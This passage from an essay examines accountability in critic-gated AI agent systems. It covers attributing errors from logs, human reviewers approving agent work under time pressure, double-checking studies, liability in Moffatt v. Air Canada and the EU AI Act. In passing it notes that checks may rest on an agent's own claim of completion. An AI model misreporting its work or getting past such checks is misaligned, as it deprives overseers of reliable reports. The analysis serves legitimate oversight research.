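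The method's flags on individual decisions were even less reliable. Of the decisions it flagged as misusing information, 59.5% were the decisive error in one group of runs with planted errors, but only 11.9% were the decisive error in runs that failed naturally. Many of the other flagged decisions may have been real mistakes that later steps corrected or that did not affect the result.

These methods are more useful to engineers than to anyone assigning blame for a single failure. Zhang and colleagues found that even their weak methods, when applied to all the logs of one system, correctly identified the agent that caused the most failures. That result can help a developer decide which agent to improve, but it doesn't tell a customer who lost money on one report what happened in that run.

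### The standard definition rarely blames a critic

None of these experiments tests a critic-gated system, and their definition of a decisive error fits such systems badly. In the cloud-bill example, suppose the criteria had required a comparison with the PDF and the critic had approved the wrong amount anyway. Correcting either the producer's misreading or the critic's verdict would have prevented the wrong report, so both errors are decisive. But the definition attributes the whole failure to the producer's error because it came first.

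The same happens whenever a critic approves a mistake that the producer could have avoided. Under this definition, a critic is at fault only if it causes an error, for example by rejecting a correct draft that the producer then makes worse. An engineer can use the definition to find where a run first went wrong, but a company can't use it to judge whether its safeguard worked.

When an approved output contains an error, an investigator has to ask separately who introduced it and which critics should have caught it. A critic should have caught the error if the criteria covered it and the critic had the evidence to see it. Investigators can answer much of this from the records of a critic-gated system, if those records include what each critic saw. The records might also make the original error easier to find, since gates divide a long run into short stretches and attribution works best on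 short logs. None of these studies tested whether gates help in this way.

### Named approvers, or signatures without understanding

Supporters of critic-gated designs argue that separating duties makes responsibility clearer. If a chart critic approves a chart and a code critic approves the code, each approval covers a definite claim. Vijayaraghavan and colleagues extend this to people by letting a system send approvals and escalations to different users. A financial controller could approve the accounting rules while an engineer approved access to the data, so that each would approve only what they understood.

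Romanchuk and Bondar (2026) argue in *The Responsibility Vacuum* that this arrangement breaks down at scale. They consider software teams in which agents write changes, automated tests check them, and a named person must approve each one before release. To answer for a decision, that person needs both the authority to make it and the capacity to understand it, which requires enough time, attention and access to the work. A responsibility vacuum exists when a decision has been made but no one had both the authority and the capacity.

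A reviewer who needs 20 minutes to understand a change can properly review 24 in an eight-hour day. If agents submit 120, she has four minutes for each and will probably approve most of them because the automated checks passed. The log records the same approval under her name whether she studied the change or only glanced at the checks. After a failure, she points to the checks, which may rely on an agent's own report that it had finished.

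Romanchuk and Bondar also claim that adding automated checks makes the problem worse, because reviewers rely on the results and spend less time on the work. They support their argument with schematic examples and say it needs no empirical validation. That is reasonable for the arithmetic of a working day, but an experiment could test their claim about how reviewers behave.

The system may become more reliable even if reviewers check less carefully when a critic is present. Suppose 10 of 100 changes are faulty. A reviewer working alone catches half of them, so five get through. A critic that catches 70% would let three through, even if the reviewer stopped checking. Users would get fewer faulty changes, but the reviewer would not understand the changes approved in her name.

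Romanchuk and Bondar see three options for a company: limit the number of decisions to what people can review, make someone responsible for a whole batch or system, or let the system decide and accept liability as an organisation. Critics can support responsibility for a batch, because a calibrated threshold limits the error rate among approved outputs as a group. A manager could answer for that rate, though she could not honestly vouch for each output, and she could check it by having people examine a random sample.

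Sion and April propose giving the human reviewer less to read. She would examine the contract and an assurance report instead of the code. For each requirement, the report would show whether the verifier confirmed it, how strong the evidence is, and what remains unchecked, such as how a payment service behaves when several servers retry at once. It would give no overall trust score. Its length should depend on the number of requirements rather than the amount of code, so the reviewer would have a better chance of understanding what she signs. Their study did not produce such reports, so nobody knows whether people would read them more carefully than a list of passed tests.

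### When two people check the same thing

Many hospitals have long required two nurses to check certain medicines. Koyama, Maddox and colleagues (2020), in *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors*, reviewed 13 studies and judged three to be of good quality. One of those found significantly fewer errors with double-checking, another found no association, and the third reported only how often nurses followed the rule. The reviewers concluded there was not enough evidence to say two checks are better than one.

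Part of the reason may be how nurses carry out the second check. Westbrook, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors*, observed 5,140 doses at a children's hospital, 3,563 of which required a double-check. For 92.5% of the doses that required one, the first nurse shared information that could influence the second, and the two checked independently for only 1%. Doses that received the required double-check did not have detectably fewer errors, but too few went without one to rule out a moderate benefit. When double-checking was optional, the doses nurses chose to double-check had fewer errors.

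These studies suggest that a second signature achieves little if the second person starts from the first one's answer. They do not prove that each nurse relied on the other, which psychologists call diffusion of responsibility. Someone who reviews a report marked "approved by three critics" also starts from an earlier answer. To avoid this, a company could have reviewers judge a sample of outputs before seeing the critics' verdicts, which would also measure how many errors the critics miss.

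The evidence applies less directly to the critics themselves. A critic does not get tired or hurry to finish a shift, and a developer can keep it from seeing earlier verdicts. Critics with similar training can still miss the same errors, even when they cannot see each other's verdicts.

### A critic is not an auditor

The comparison with auditing supports the rule that nobody should approve their own work, but the reasons an auditor's signature carries weight do not apply to critic agents. Auditors sign a published opinion. Clients can sue them for negligence, and regulators can fine them or bar them from practice. Independence rules forbid them to hold shares in a client or to keep the accounts they will later audit.

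A critic agent has no money, licence or reputation to lose, so it suffers no consequence if it approves a false report, and the next copy runs as before. Vijayaraghavan and colleagues write that their agents have "opposing incentives", but these come from instructions. The company that sells the system writes those instructions, chooses the critics' models and decides how many retries to allow. It has a commercial reason to avoid critics that reject too much. Audit firms face a similar pressure because their clients pay them, which is one reason regulators supervise them.

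A critic agent is more like an internal control, such as a rule in banking software that blocks a large transfer until a second employee approves it. Internal controls prevent many errors, but when a fraud gets past one, the managers who chose the control, not the software, are expected to answer for it.

A company could make critic approval more like an audit by paying an outside firm to choose, configure and run the critics, and to accept liability for errors the critics should have caught. The critics would then have the managerial independence that Sion and April require, and the firm would have a stake in each approval being correct. The firm would need access to the evidence, or it would be vouching for summaries that the producer's side had prepared.

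### Who is liable

A critic agent cannot be sued, because the law does not treat software as a person. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a chatbot on the airline's website told a passenger he could claim a bereavement discount after travelling, but another page on the site said he could not. The airline suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions. British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal rejected this argument and held the airline responsible for everything on its website. It found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and awarded the passenger about C$650 in damages.

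The tribunal handles small claims and its decisions do not bind courts, but its reasoning would apply equally if a critic had approved the chatbot's answer, because the airline would still have given the wrong information. A critic that compared each answer with the published policy might have prevented the error or helped the airline argue that it had taken reasonable care. The tribunal also saw no reason why the passenger should have checked one part of the website against another, so a company should not count on blaming a customer for failing to check an approved answer.

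The EU's AI Act (Regulation 2024/1689) requires record-keeping and human oversight only for "high-risk" systems, such as those used to select job applicants or assess people's credit. An invoice reconciliation tool would not normally count as high-risk. High-risk systems must automatically log events over their lifetime, and their suppliers and the organisations that use them must generally keep the logs under their control for at least six months.

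The Act also requires that people can oversee these systems effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, guard against relying on it too much, and override or stop it. Organisations that use such a system must assign this work to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. In Romanchuk and Bondar's terms, the Act requires both authority and capacity, although it sets no minimum time for each decision. A critic agent cannot fulfil this duty because the overseer must be human.

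These duties do not apply yet because an amending law that came into force in July 2026 postponed them, as *The National Law Review* reported that month in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses that the Act lists, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover.

Approval by a critic therefore does not by itself shift liability between the parties, though a contract can. A company that publishes wrong accounts usually has to answer for them, and may then try to recover its losses from the supplier of the system. The supplier might reply that the customer approved the acceptance criteria, including the one that did not require totals to be compared with the PDFs. Whether that defence works would depend on the contract, the applicable law, and whether the customer could reasonably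 have noticed the omission. The log would be important evidence for either side, since it might show that the supplier had carefully tested for the error, or that a critic had correctly objected and an employee had released the report anyway.
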